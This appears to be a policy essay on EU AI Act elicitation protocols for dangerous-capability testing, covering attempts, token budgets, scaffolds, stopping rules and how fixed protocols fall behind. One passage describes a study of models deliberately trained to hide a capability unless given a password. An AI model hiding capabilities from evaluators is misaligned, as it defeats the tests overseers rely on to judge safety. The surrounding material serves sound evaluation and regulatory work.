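*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes a way to reduce vagueness without setting a standard. The AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers have to make judgments that science alone cannot settle. For each point, a developer would record its decision and the principles behind it. The Office could then compare companies, spot outliers and challenge particular choices.

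When GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a capability test, for example, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. Martino Lena finds this defensible but points out that the system card presents it as a technical detail. The choice can decide a case. Suppose the model had refused 30 of the 78 tasks it failed in the developer's test. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 22, below the threshold of 50, while counting them as successes gives 52.

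A taxonomy for elicitation might include the treatment of refusals, the misuse actor, the number of attempts and the reason for stopping. The Code already requires signatories to keep justifications for some of their methods, but Martino Lena argues that it lets them define which decisions are worth disclosing. With a fixed list, a developer that failed to disclose a listed decision would be in breach.

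A developer could still record "one attempt per task, to save money" and comply with the taxonomy. In California, that entry might have no further consequences. In the EU, the AI Office could use it as evidence that the developer had fallen short of the state of the art, because Article 55 sets a standard that the developer did not write.

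## Whether adequate elicitation can be written down in numbers

Under Martino Lena's taxonomy, a developer could be required to record how many attempts it allowed. To write a fixed protocol, someone must decide how many attempts are enough and make a similar decision for every other setting that changes the score. Some of these settings are easy to express as numbers, but others can hardly be expressed that way at all.

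| Item | Why it changes the score | Possible unit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Each one is another chance to succeed | Attempts per task | Attempts can be too short to be useful |
| Tokens | Longer runs let the model explore and correct mistakes | Total tokens per attempt | A wasteful scaffold uses them up quickly |
| Scaffold | It keeps the model working after errors and through long tasks | A named program, or a minimum score with a known model | The best scaffold may differ between models |
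| Tools | They let the model run code or look things up | A list | Internet access may let the model find the answers |
| Prompts | Clear instructions prevent needless failures | Versions tried | Ten poor prompts still count as ten |
| Further training | It can bring out abilities that prompts miss | Training examples, or computing cost | The amount needed depends on the model and the data |
| Version without refusals | Safeguards no longer cause failures | Yes or no, or a maximum refusal rate | Some refusals are hard to spot |
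| Staff skill | Skilled testers find and fix more causes of failure | Years of experience, or results with a known model | Qualifications are a weak guide to skill |
| Working days | Testers have longer to find faults | Staff days | A team can spend them badly |
| Stopping rule | Ending early misses later gains | Gain from the last doubling of tokens | A poor set-up may stop improving early |

### How many attempts are enough

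Attempts are the easiest item to count. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of solving a task, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. A developer that allows one attempt per task could therefore see the model fail almost every time on tasks that a persistent attacker would very probably solve.

The same formula gives the success rates a run of failures can rule out. A model that fails ten attempts in a row could still have a success rate of 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten in about one test out of 20. Ruling out a 5% success rate with the same confidence takes 59 failed attempts, and ruling out 1% takes 299. To set the number of attempts, a protocol's drafters would have to choose the smallest success rate they want the test to catch.

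The formula can mislead if p is an average over many tasks. A model that solves each of 10 tasks half the time and never solves the other 90 has an average success rate of 5%, but ten attempts per task raise its score only to about 10%, not the 40% the formula gives. Attempts can also share a cause of failure. If a bug in the scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions, the fiftieth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

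Attempts within a single run are even less independent, because the model remembers its earlier answers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, received far more tokens than usual on five sets of tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Every model used the same simple scaffold and made ten runs at each task, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on four of the five task sets ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

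The table above omits feedback, which can matter as much as anything in it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-knowledge questions, allowing more answers raised scores by 25 percentage points with feedback but only 9 without. An attacker can usually tell whether an exploit has worked, so a realistic cyber test would normally give the model that information too.

A protocol would also need to specify whether its token limit applies to each attempt or to all attempts combined. "Ten attempts and 50 million tokens per task" could mean 5 million tokens per attempt or 50 million, a tenfold difference in cost. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. The ten short runs raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Three of the newer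 models did worse with ten short runs on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, though the experiment used only 12 of the problems. A rule that required ten attempts but let developers shorten each one to save money could therefore make some tests weaker.

### How many tokens are enough

The evidence that token budgets matter is strongest for cyber tasks, which the invented dispute is about. AISI and the security company Irregular ran recent models on their private cyber tests with much larger token budgets than usual. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget.

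AISI illustrates the danger with a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or a little more than 5 points per doubling. At the same slope, the developer in the invented case would have raised its score from 22 to about 47 by giving its one attempt per task 50 million tokens instead of 2 million. With 100 million tokens it would have reached about 52, so the same team with the same scaffold could have landed on either side of the threshold of 50 depending only on the token budget in the protocol.

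The effect is also large when testers express capability as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best current models' 80%-reliability horizon on AISI's cyber tasks from about two hours to 14.

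A fixed budget makes most sense where gains level off, because any budget beyond that point would be enough for everyone. The experiment by McFadyen and colleagues shows that gains level off at very different budgets.

| Task set | Usual budget, in tokens | Expanded budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
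| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

HealthBench provides the strongest support for a fixed budget, because every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens and a budget 600 times larger added almost nothing. The small gains from larger budgets on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are less informative because the usual budgets there were already large. AISI found that performance on those two benchmarks was about 25% higher with 10 million tokens than with 1 million. More tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit.

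There is some evidence from outside AISI that curves flatten. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, found diminishing returns and an eventual plateau in every period of model releases it examined. This is compatible with AISI's results if the plateau for cyber tasks lies beyond the budgets that testers have tried. But a drafter needs to know where the plateau is to put a number in a standard, and AISI did not reach one on short cyber tasks with any of the ten models it tested at up to 50 million tokens.

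A small budget can also be enough when models solve the tasks within it. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite with a cap of only 2.5 million tokens. If the only question is whether the models could do those tasks, there is no point in arguing about whether the tests should have allowed 50 million tokens. The size of the budget matters most for a model near a threshold, which is also where a developer has the most to lose from a higher score.

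A token limit needs to specify which tokens count. Some published tests limit output tokens, while others limit turns or hours. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning, and estimate that the usual limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro equals about 16 million tokens. A developer that counted only output tokens could report a much smaller number for the same test.

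### Scaffolds, training and skill

A token budget is hard to interpret unless the scaffold is also specified. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared scaffolds on two models and found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens used per solved task, although the share of tasks solved differed by no more than eight percentage points. In the extreme case, 10 million tokens with the least efficient scaffold would accomplish about as much as 250,000 with the most efficient one. A protocol therefore needs either to control the scaffold or to set a generous token budget.

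The evidence is mixed on whether an elaborate scaffold brings out much more capability. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial coding agents against METR's default scaffolds. Neither product outperformed the default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, despite the work the companies had put into these agents. But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that scaffolds built for a particular benchmark can beat one general-purpose scaffold. A standard, fairly simple scaffold may therefore be good enough for ordinary programming tasks, but I would not want a protocol to assume the same for every kind of dangerous capability.

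A standards body could specify the results a scaffold has to achieve instead of naming a particular scaffold. METR (2024) recommends that testers apply their whole procedure to a reference model and check that the score matches expectations. Similarly, a protocol could accept any scaffold that solved, say, at least 40 of 100 practice tasks with a named older model. This check would also measure the testers' skill more directly than the PhD or three years' experience that the Code gives as examples. But a scaffold that suits an old model may not suit a new one, and the AI Security Institute describes current elicitation methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks". The check would therefore catch an incompetent set-up more reliably than a competent one that doesn't suit the new model.

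Further training is harder to specify. *The Elicitation Game* tested elicitation techniques on models deliberately trained to hide a capability unless they received a password. A summary of the paper reports that further training recovered the hidden capability best, and recommends that evaluators use it wherever possible. Because these models were built to hide what they could do, the ranking may not carry over to ordinary ones, but it is still a reason to doubt a protocol that prescribes hundreds of attempts with different prompts and no training. The ranking doesn't show how many training examples a protocol should require, though, and a number taken from one model could be far too low for another.

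### When testers may stop

A stopping rule could replace a fixed budget. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the end of a test. They take the gain from the last doubling of the token budget and divide it by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, to get the percentage-point gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If that gain is less than one point, they call the remaining growth weak.

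They use the measure only to describe their results, but a protocol could require developers to keep doubling the budget until the last doubling adds less than 0.3 points. In a test of 100 tasks with one attempt each, one more success adds a full point, so testers could stop only after a doubling that added no successes. With five attempts per task, they could stop after a doubling that added at most one success across the 500 attempts. In tests this small, a doubling could fall below the threshold by chance, so the rule would probably need to require two such doublings in a row.

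A flat curve can also mean that the set-up is poor. If a scaffold loses track of long tasks, extra tokens will stop helping early, and the developer with the worse scaffold could finish testing first. In a long simulated network attack, two of the five models AISI tested had levelled off by 100 million tokens. One, Sonnet 4.5, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the other, Mythos Preview, had levelled off at high performance. The shape of the curve would not distinguish either case from a bad scaffold.

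METR's guidelines take a different approach, based on the causes of failure. Testers work on a set of practice tasks and sort the failures by how easily they could fix them. They must fix or make allowance for all spurious failures, such as bugs, refusals, or answers the model submits without checking despite having plenty of tokens left. They may stop when they have also dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five causes if new ones keep appearing. They then run the real test, and an outsider can read the transcripts to check whether the rules allow the remaining failures.

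Applying this rule to the invented case would mean examining the 78 tasks that the developer's model failed. If 30 of those runs ended when the scaffold stopped at an error message, the developer should have fixed the scaffold, however many tokens it had allowed the model. If the model had misunderstood a difficult technical concept in most of them, the developer would have a much better defence. Deciding what counts as an easy fix requires judgment, so the two sides could still disagree, but about particular transcripts. METR had not done a full evaluation by this method when it published the guidelines, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

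The two rules would work better together. A developer would first have to fix the obvious faults and then increase the budget until the score stopped rising. On cyber tasks, the score may keep rising for a very long time, so the protocol would still need an upper limit on the budget. AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether more computation stops helping on harder tasks. It is also trying to forecast the results of high-budget runs from lower-budget ones.

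### What existing texts fix

None of the closest candidates among published guidance sets a minimum number of attempts or tokens. Under METR's example protocol, testers use "the appropriate token budget for each task, for the appropriate number of runs". METR's elicitation guidelines are more specific about what the model needs. At a minimum, it should be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its working memory, and it should have had basic training in following instructions and using tools. After the test, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so, which is very close to what a regulator does in a re-test.

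The numbers given by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science concern how testers divide up the tasks. As a starting point, its guide suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for adjusting the set-up and 20–30% for the final score. Keeping the groups separate prevents testers from tuning their prompts to the tasks that count, but it also makes the final score less precise. With 100 tasks, only about 25 would count, and a model that could solve half of such tasks might score anywhere from 30% to 70%. The guide notes that the size of each group matters more than the percentages, so a developer could avoid this problem by using more tasks.

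The guide recommends running several trials per task, balanced against the budget, and documenting the settings, including reasoning effort, safeguards and the company hosting the model. But it does not cover tests of agents that use tools over long tasks, where tokens and scaffolds matter most. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2, released in January 2026, has a similar purpose. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's principles for test design as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization, which is NIST's term for elicitation. These principles can conflict, since giving every model the same prompt makes them easier to compare, but the prompt may suit one of them badly. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith,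 2026) reports that the draft singles out internet access as an especially consequential choice.

The Princeton researchers objected that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and used five per task in their own study of 14 models. Five may be plenty for measuring how consistently a model performs, which was their aim. A safety test looking for a rare success needs many more, so a number that is sensible in one standard could be badly wrong in another.

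Other work is moving towards recording choices or tailoring tests. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation plan in advance and reporting the results. Two of its authors work at the AI Office. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second NIST draft, released in August, that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST's draft uses definitions of terms such as reliability from the international standard ISO/IEC TS 5723, but these don't set a level of effort. The Commission's 2023 request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC covered high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models.

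### Working back from an attacker

If experiments can't supply an upper limit, the resources of a misuse actor might. The Code requires developers to match the elicitation ability of relevant misuse actors but doesn't quantify that ability. But for security against theft and intrusion, its glossary describes one outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The same group could serve as an example for elicitation.

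Suppose the ten people work for four months of 20 working days each and cost €500 a day. Suppose also that the only other expense is the model and that a euro is worth a dollar. In AISI's cyber tests of early 2026, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which is the figure used in the table.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the attacker | Ten professionals, four months, €1 million | Value judgment |
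| Count the labour | 800 staff days | Arithmetic |
| Subtract €400,000 in pay | €600,000 for using the model | Estimate |
| Divide by the price of a run | 10,000 runs, or up to 500 billion tokens | Prices in early 2026 |
| Spread the runs over 100 test tasks | 100 attempts and up to 5 billion tokens per task | Assumption about how to match the attacker |

The result is 100 times the regulator's 50 million tokens per task and 2,500 times the developer's 2 million. At the same price, the developer's entire test would have cost about $240 in tokens and the regulator's about $6,000. For a company facing a possible fine of €15 million or more, neither sum is a good reason to stop. Most developers of the largest models could afford even the full €600,000.

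Staff time is harder to match. To put in 800 staff days within the Code's example of 20 business days, a developer would need 40 people. It might need far fewer, because its staff know the model better than an attacker would and can change it directly. But nobody has a reliable way to convert days of a criminal hacker's work into days of work by the engineers who trained the model.

The last step in the table is also open to challenge, because an attacker could spend the whole budget on one target instead of spreading it across 100 test tasks. Matching that would take 10,000 attempts per task and cost €60 million for the full test. Even then, if a model succeeded on average once in 10,000 independent attempts, the developer would have a 37% chance of seeing only failures on a task, while an attacker with the same number of attempts would have a 63% chance of success. Ruling out that success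 rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 failed attempts per task. Real attackers probably get far fewer useful attempts, since defenders notice repeated break-ins and many attempts would fail for the same reason.

Irregular's measure, cost per success, avoids some of this. It divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At $60 a run and a success rate of 5%, each success costs $1,200, so the ten professionals could afford about 500 of them. A protocol could compare this cost with the attacker's budget without making the developer spend that whole budget. AISI also suggests using the measure to choose a token limit, because cost per success first falls as runs get longer, then rises when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail. However, a wealthy attacker might continue well past the point where cost per success is lowest. The measure also gives no figure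 for a task that the model never solves.

Task length also limits the whole exercise. AISI roughly estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. The 50-million-token runs in the table therefore suit tasks that take a person hours. Ten people working for months could attempt much larger projects, and 5 billion tokens might cover only one or a few attempts at a project of that size.

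Better data could improve the estimates of pay, prices and task length, and the prices will need regular revision. Data alone can't settle the first step. If the drafters chose a hobbyist with €6,000 to spend on the model, the same calculation would give one attempt per task instead of 100. Experts can estimate how many such hobbyists and professional groups exist, and how much damage each could do, but somebody still has to decide which of those risks the public should accept. Under the Code, that decision begins with the developer, which writes the risk scenario.

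## How fast a written protocol falls behind the models

The calculation for the ten-person attacker used prices from early 2026, so a standard that adopted it would start going out of date before it was published. How far it fell behind would depend on how quickly the models and the attackers' resources change, and on how quickly a committee or regulator can rewrite the protocol.

### The speed of the models

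In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

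Both estimates rely on a small number of models, and only six of AISI's tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. Still, when AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate tests on software tasks imply 4.2 months. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with more allowance for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an individual model's time horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is therefore better established than any one model's time horizon, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger experts on the harder tasks.

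Prices are changing even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The decline slows from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. None of the five benchmarks covers hacking. The 13-fold figure also includes savings from switching to smaller, newer models that reach the same score, so it doesn't mean a dollar buys 13 times as many tokens from the model under test.

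Computing capacity is a third measure. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, Li combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Suppose an attacker's budget grows by a factor of g each year. A fixed testing budget that matched it at the start will be 1/g^t of it after t years.

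| Assumed growth in the attacker's means | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold a year, like raw computing power | 62% | 38% | 15% |
| 4.6-fold a year, like capacity to run agents | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 13-fold a year, like the fall in the price of a given score | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |

If an attacker's resources grow 4.6-fold a year, the protocol's fixed budget covers less than half of them after about five and a half months. The two tests in the hypothetical dispute were six months apart, slightly longer than that.

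Total computing capacity is only a rough measure of what one attacker can use. Many more people and companies are using it, and a criminal group's share may not grow at all. Epoch AI warns that if current trends continue, a shortage of computing power is likely and will raise the price of access to the most capable models. An attacker with a fixed budget could then afford fewer runs.

However, attackers can avoid buying from the leading companies by downloading open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and running them on rented computers. AISI found two such models performing about as well on its cyber tasks as closed models released four and five months earlier, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap at six to seven months. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, an open-weight model used security patches that had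 not yet reached users to build working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. At that price, the hobbyist with €6,000 from the earlier calculation could have paid for all six. A protocol that treats hobbyists as a minor threat can therefore become outdated even if its token budget keeps up.

The score falls behind much more slowly than the token budget, because each doubling of tokens adds a roughly constant number of points. At the slope in AISI's earlier example, 4.6-fold annual growth would leave a fixed budget about 12 points short after one year and 24 after two. If the threshold is 50 out of 100, a model that scores 3 under a two-year-old protocol would probably still fall below it with a current budget, but one that scores 40 under a one-year-old protocol could reach it.

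### Tests that have already aged

Token budgets for cyber tests became outdated suddenly in late 2025. Until then, extra budget rarely changed the results, because many models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. According to AISI, models released that November could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. A committee that chose 2 million tokens in October 2025 would have had sound evidence for its choice, but the evidence would have changed within weeks.

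The test tasks can also become too easy. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A protocol that names its test tasks therefore needs new ones from time to time, even if its budgets and scaffold are still adequate.

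AISI still caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, although it knows the cap understates what models can do. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. A regulator could likewise keep an old protocol to track trends, but it should not use that protocol to decide whether a new model is safe to release.

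### How far academic tests lag

*Frontier Lag* studies AI testing in academic papers, where nobody has to keep the tests current. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and used a language model to select those that tested named AI models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 qualified. For each of these, they compared the tested model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

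The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about nine months apart. This lag was growing by 4.07 points a year.

But only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of them. Among the 746 papers with both a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates inflate the larger figure, or researchers who record their dates tend to use newer models. There is good evidence that academic tests lag, but the size of the lag is uncertain.

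The index measures the model, not the elicitation, which the audit could check only from what the papers disclosed. Of 524 full-text papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 111 reported whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small weaknesses in a test can compound. If nine settings each bring out 95% of the capability they could, and their effects multiply, the whole test brings out 63%. At 90% each, it brings out 39%. These figures are illustrative, and one good setting can partly make up for a poor one.

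None of this measures how quickly an official protocol would age. Much of the academic gap comes from using old or cheap models, and this part, the largest, mostly disappears when a developer tests its own newest model. Developers also have more money than most university researchers and a legal duty to test. Outdated elicitation would still be a problem. A protocol with nine slightly outdated settings could miss a good deal of capability even if each setting looked reasonable on its own. Missing dates would also remain a problem, because nobody can judge whether a test was up to date without knowing when it took place.

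### The speed of the rules

The Code's Safety and Security chapter took nine months to draft and appeared in July 2025. The AI Act sets no interval for reviewing it, and Article 56(8) only requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews "as appropriate", particularly in light of emerging standards. The drafting chairs suggested a two-year cycle, which would put the first review in mid-2027. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute page, they accept that a review could be less thorough than the original drafting, which would save some time. They also suggested emergency updates for exceptional cases, but a better scaffold that appears every few months would hardly qualify.

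If the drafters of the Code had set a token budget three months before publication and left it unchanged until a review two years after publication, the budget would be 27 months old at the review. With 4.6-fold growth a year, it would then equal about 3% of the budget available to the attacker.

European standards have been slower. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the most delayed drafts. The Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models, so an elicitation standard would need a separate request. If CEN and CENELEC met a deadline as long as the first one, a standard requested in January 2027 would arrive at the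 end of 2028.

A committee could set the numbers last so that they are current at publication, but European standards ordinarily go up to five years between reviews. I see no realistic way for a standard on this schedule to contain a useful token budget unless some other mechanism updates it.

A developer's own framework can change fastest. Under the Code, a signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

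### Expiry dates and spare budget

The simplest way to stop an outdated protocol from protecting developers is to give it an expiry date. A developer that began its test before that date would have the safe harbor, and one that began later would face the open duty unless a new version had come out.

Drafters can work out a protocol's lifetime from the growth rate. If they want the budget to cover at least half of the attacker's means and expect those means to grow 4.6-fold a year, the protocol should expire after five or six months. They can also start with a larger budget than the attacker has. A budget 4.6 times what is needed at the start stays sufficient for one year, and a budget 21 times what is needed at the start stays sufficient for two.

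For automated cyber tests, this spare budget can be cheap. The regulator's test in the invented case cost about $6,000 in tokens. If that matched the attacker's budget at the start, a test 21 times as large would cost about $127,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Applying the same multiple to match the group with €600,000 would cost nearly €13 million. Spare tokens would not help if the prescribed scaffold became obsolete.

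An expiry date does little to reduce certainty while the protocol is in force, but it causes problems as it approaches. A developer might rush a test to finish under the old version, or test early and release the model much later. The law could address both by applying the version in force when the test began, provided that the developer released the model within, say, three months. A late replacement would be a worse problem, and the history of the European standards suggests that drafters would often be late. If the regulator then let the old version lapse, careful developers would lose their protection through no fault of their own. Extending it would defeat the purpose of the expiry date.

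#### How NIST retires cryptographic algorithms

NIST has long retired technical standards on a schedule. It decides which cryptographic algorithms American federal agencies may use, and usually announces years in advance when it will retire one. One example is SHA-1, which computes a short fingerprint of a file so that anyone can check whether the file has changed. Researchers found a theoretical weakness in it in 2005, and NIST barred agencies from using it for most new digital signatures after 2013. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same fingerprint. In December 2022, NIST gave agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1 altogether.

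NIST retires algorithms in stages. An algorithm can be "acceptable", "deprecated" (users may continue but must accept some risk) or "disallowed", and there is a "legacy use" category for reading data protected earlier. An elicitation protocol could have similar stages. A current version might give a conclusive defence, a deprecated one a rebuttable presumption, and a withdrawn one no protection for new tests. Tests completed under an earlier version would keep the protection they had at the time. Each version's protection would then end gradually, which would give a committee that is late with the next version more time.

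Elicitation differs from cryptography in that the developer has to match the attacker's effort more or less token for token, while a cryptographic defender can stay far ahead with little extra effort. NIST has planned to raise its minimum security strength from 112 bits to 128 after 2030. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so 16 more multiply it by 65,536. Even if attackers' resources grew 4.6-fold every year, they would need more than seven years to offset that increase, and the extra burden on users is small. Scaling up the regulator's $6,000 test by the same factor would cost about $393 million.

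Cryptographers also publish their attacks, and anyone can check that two files have the same fingerprint, while a better elicitation method may be a company secret, and a gain on one model may not appear on the next. On the other hand, NIST needs long schedules partly because agencies have to replace algorithms in a huge number of devices and programs, but the handful of developers covered by the Code could switch to a new testing protocol within weeks.

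### Indexing the budget

Indexing would raise the budget automatically, much as some governments raise pensions with inflation. The standard would contain a formula instead of a fixed number, so the committee would not need to meet every time models improved. A developer could calculate its budget well before a test, and the regulator could publish the figure each quarter to prevent disputes over the calculation.

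The size of the budget depends heavily on which index it follows. A budget that starts at 10 million tokens per task would reach 68 million after two years if it followed raw computing power, 212 million if it followed capacity to run agents, and 1.7 billion if it followed the fall in the price of a given benchmark score. Companies would therefore lobby over the index much as they would over the budget itself. They would also depend on whoever compiled the index, and a research group such as Epoch AI might revise its method or stop publishing.

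Measured growth rates seem more reliable than measured levels, so drafters would do better to index the budget to a growth rate than to require, for example, enough tokens for a task of a stated length. But growth rates also change, and AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, made only three months apart, imply annual growth of 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold.

Indexing is also slow to catch up with sudden jumps. In November 2025, models began to benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. At 4.6-fold growth a year, an indexed budget would have taken 18 months to rise tenfold and about 31 months to rise fiftyfold. Indexing sacrifices the least certainty of any of these designs, but it updates only the quantities in a protocol, such as budgets, and cannot replace a scaffold.

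### Revising the protocol after a trigger

Sudden jumps call for a rule that reopens the protocol when a specified event occurs. Cryptography also needs such a rule, because a retirement schedule can't account for sudden breaks. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, after it had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition for new standards.

One possible trigger for updating the protocol is a published technique, confirmed by a second team, that raises a reference model's score by at least ten points over the protocol's set-up. Another is a re-test that finds far more capability than the protocol did. A third is tasks that have become too easy, perhaps once two developers' models have solved 90% of them. The findings from November 2025 would probably have met the test for a new technique or setting, but a new scaffold that one company kept secret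 would not.

The Code already uses triggers for a different purpose. Signatories must run lighter tests at points during a model's life, which they can define by time, training compute, inference compute or user access, among other things. Triggers for testing should not depend only on new product names, because a model can change without being renamed. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview, nominally the same model, and in three of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

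How much certainty developers lose depends on whether a trigger applies to past tests. In the invented case, suppose the developer had followed the protocol exactly and the regulator's 61 tasks then counted as a failed re-test. If that result removed the developer's protection, the safe harbor would fail in the situation it was meant for. The result should instead change the protocol only for tests that begin after the regulator announces the revision. Developers would still not know how long the current version would last, but they would know that the tests they had finished would still protect them.

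Triggers also work only if there are enough re-tests to set them off. If the AI Office repeated one in ten of 120 sets of tests a year, it would complete about one re-test a month across all risks, and perhaps three a year for cyber. At that rate, a flaw in the cyber protocol could easily go unnoticed for several months.

### Guidance that the regulator can amend

The AI Office could avoid formal triggers by putting the budgets and approved scaffolds in guidance and revising them whenever it saw a reason. If it revised them every three months and took one month to prepare each revision, no budget would be more than four months old. At 4.6-fold annual growth, the budget would always cover at least 60% of the attacker's means.

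Developers would reasonably want notice of a change, since a new budget in the week before a launch could delay the launch. But each month of notice makes the protocol more out of date. Two months' notice would make the oldest budget six months old and reduce the minimum coverage to 47%. Six months' notice would reduce it to 28%. A notice period of one or two months seems acceptable, especially if the AI Office sets budgets with some margin.

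Legal force is the harder problem, because the presumption of conformity applies only to the version of a harmonised standard whose reference appears in the Official Journal, and each revision needs a new publication. A standard could fix the parts that change slowly, such as record-keeping, the order of the steps and the rules for stopping, and leave the budgets to guidance. The developer would then be presumed compliant on procedure, but following the guidance on the token budget, the main subject of the invented dispute, would only give it a strong argument. A one-year transition between versions, like the one in Ohio's cybersecurity law, would be too long for elicitation budgets.

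### A duty to go beyond an outdated protocol

None of these designs covers a developer that already knows the protocol is out of date. Suppose a model solves 22 tasks with the prescribed scaffold and 45 with a newer one that the developer's product team already uses. A law could withdraw the safe harbor unless the developer also tested with the newer scaffold and reported the result.

This duty takes effect faster than any committee could act, because it starts when the developer learns of the problem. But it also brings back part of the argument the protocol was supposed to prevent, since the two sides could dispute who in the company knew, how sure they were, and whether an informal experiment on a few tasks counted as knowledge. If the law covered what a developer should have known, it would amount to the open duty.

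Drafters could limit the damage by listing the facts that count as knowledge. The list might include a technique that the company uses in a product, one that it has published, and an internal result that beats the protocol's score by at least ten points on the same tasks. The regulator could check the first two without reading anyone's messages. For internal results, it could use the company's own records, including the changelog that the Code requires for every update to a framework, which gives a version number, a date and the reasons for the change. The developer would still be protected over techniques it had never tried, but before advising on a test, its lawyers would have to ask the engineers what they had found beyond the protocol.

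## Whether developers and models adapt to a known test

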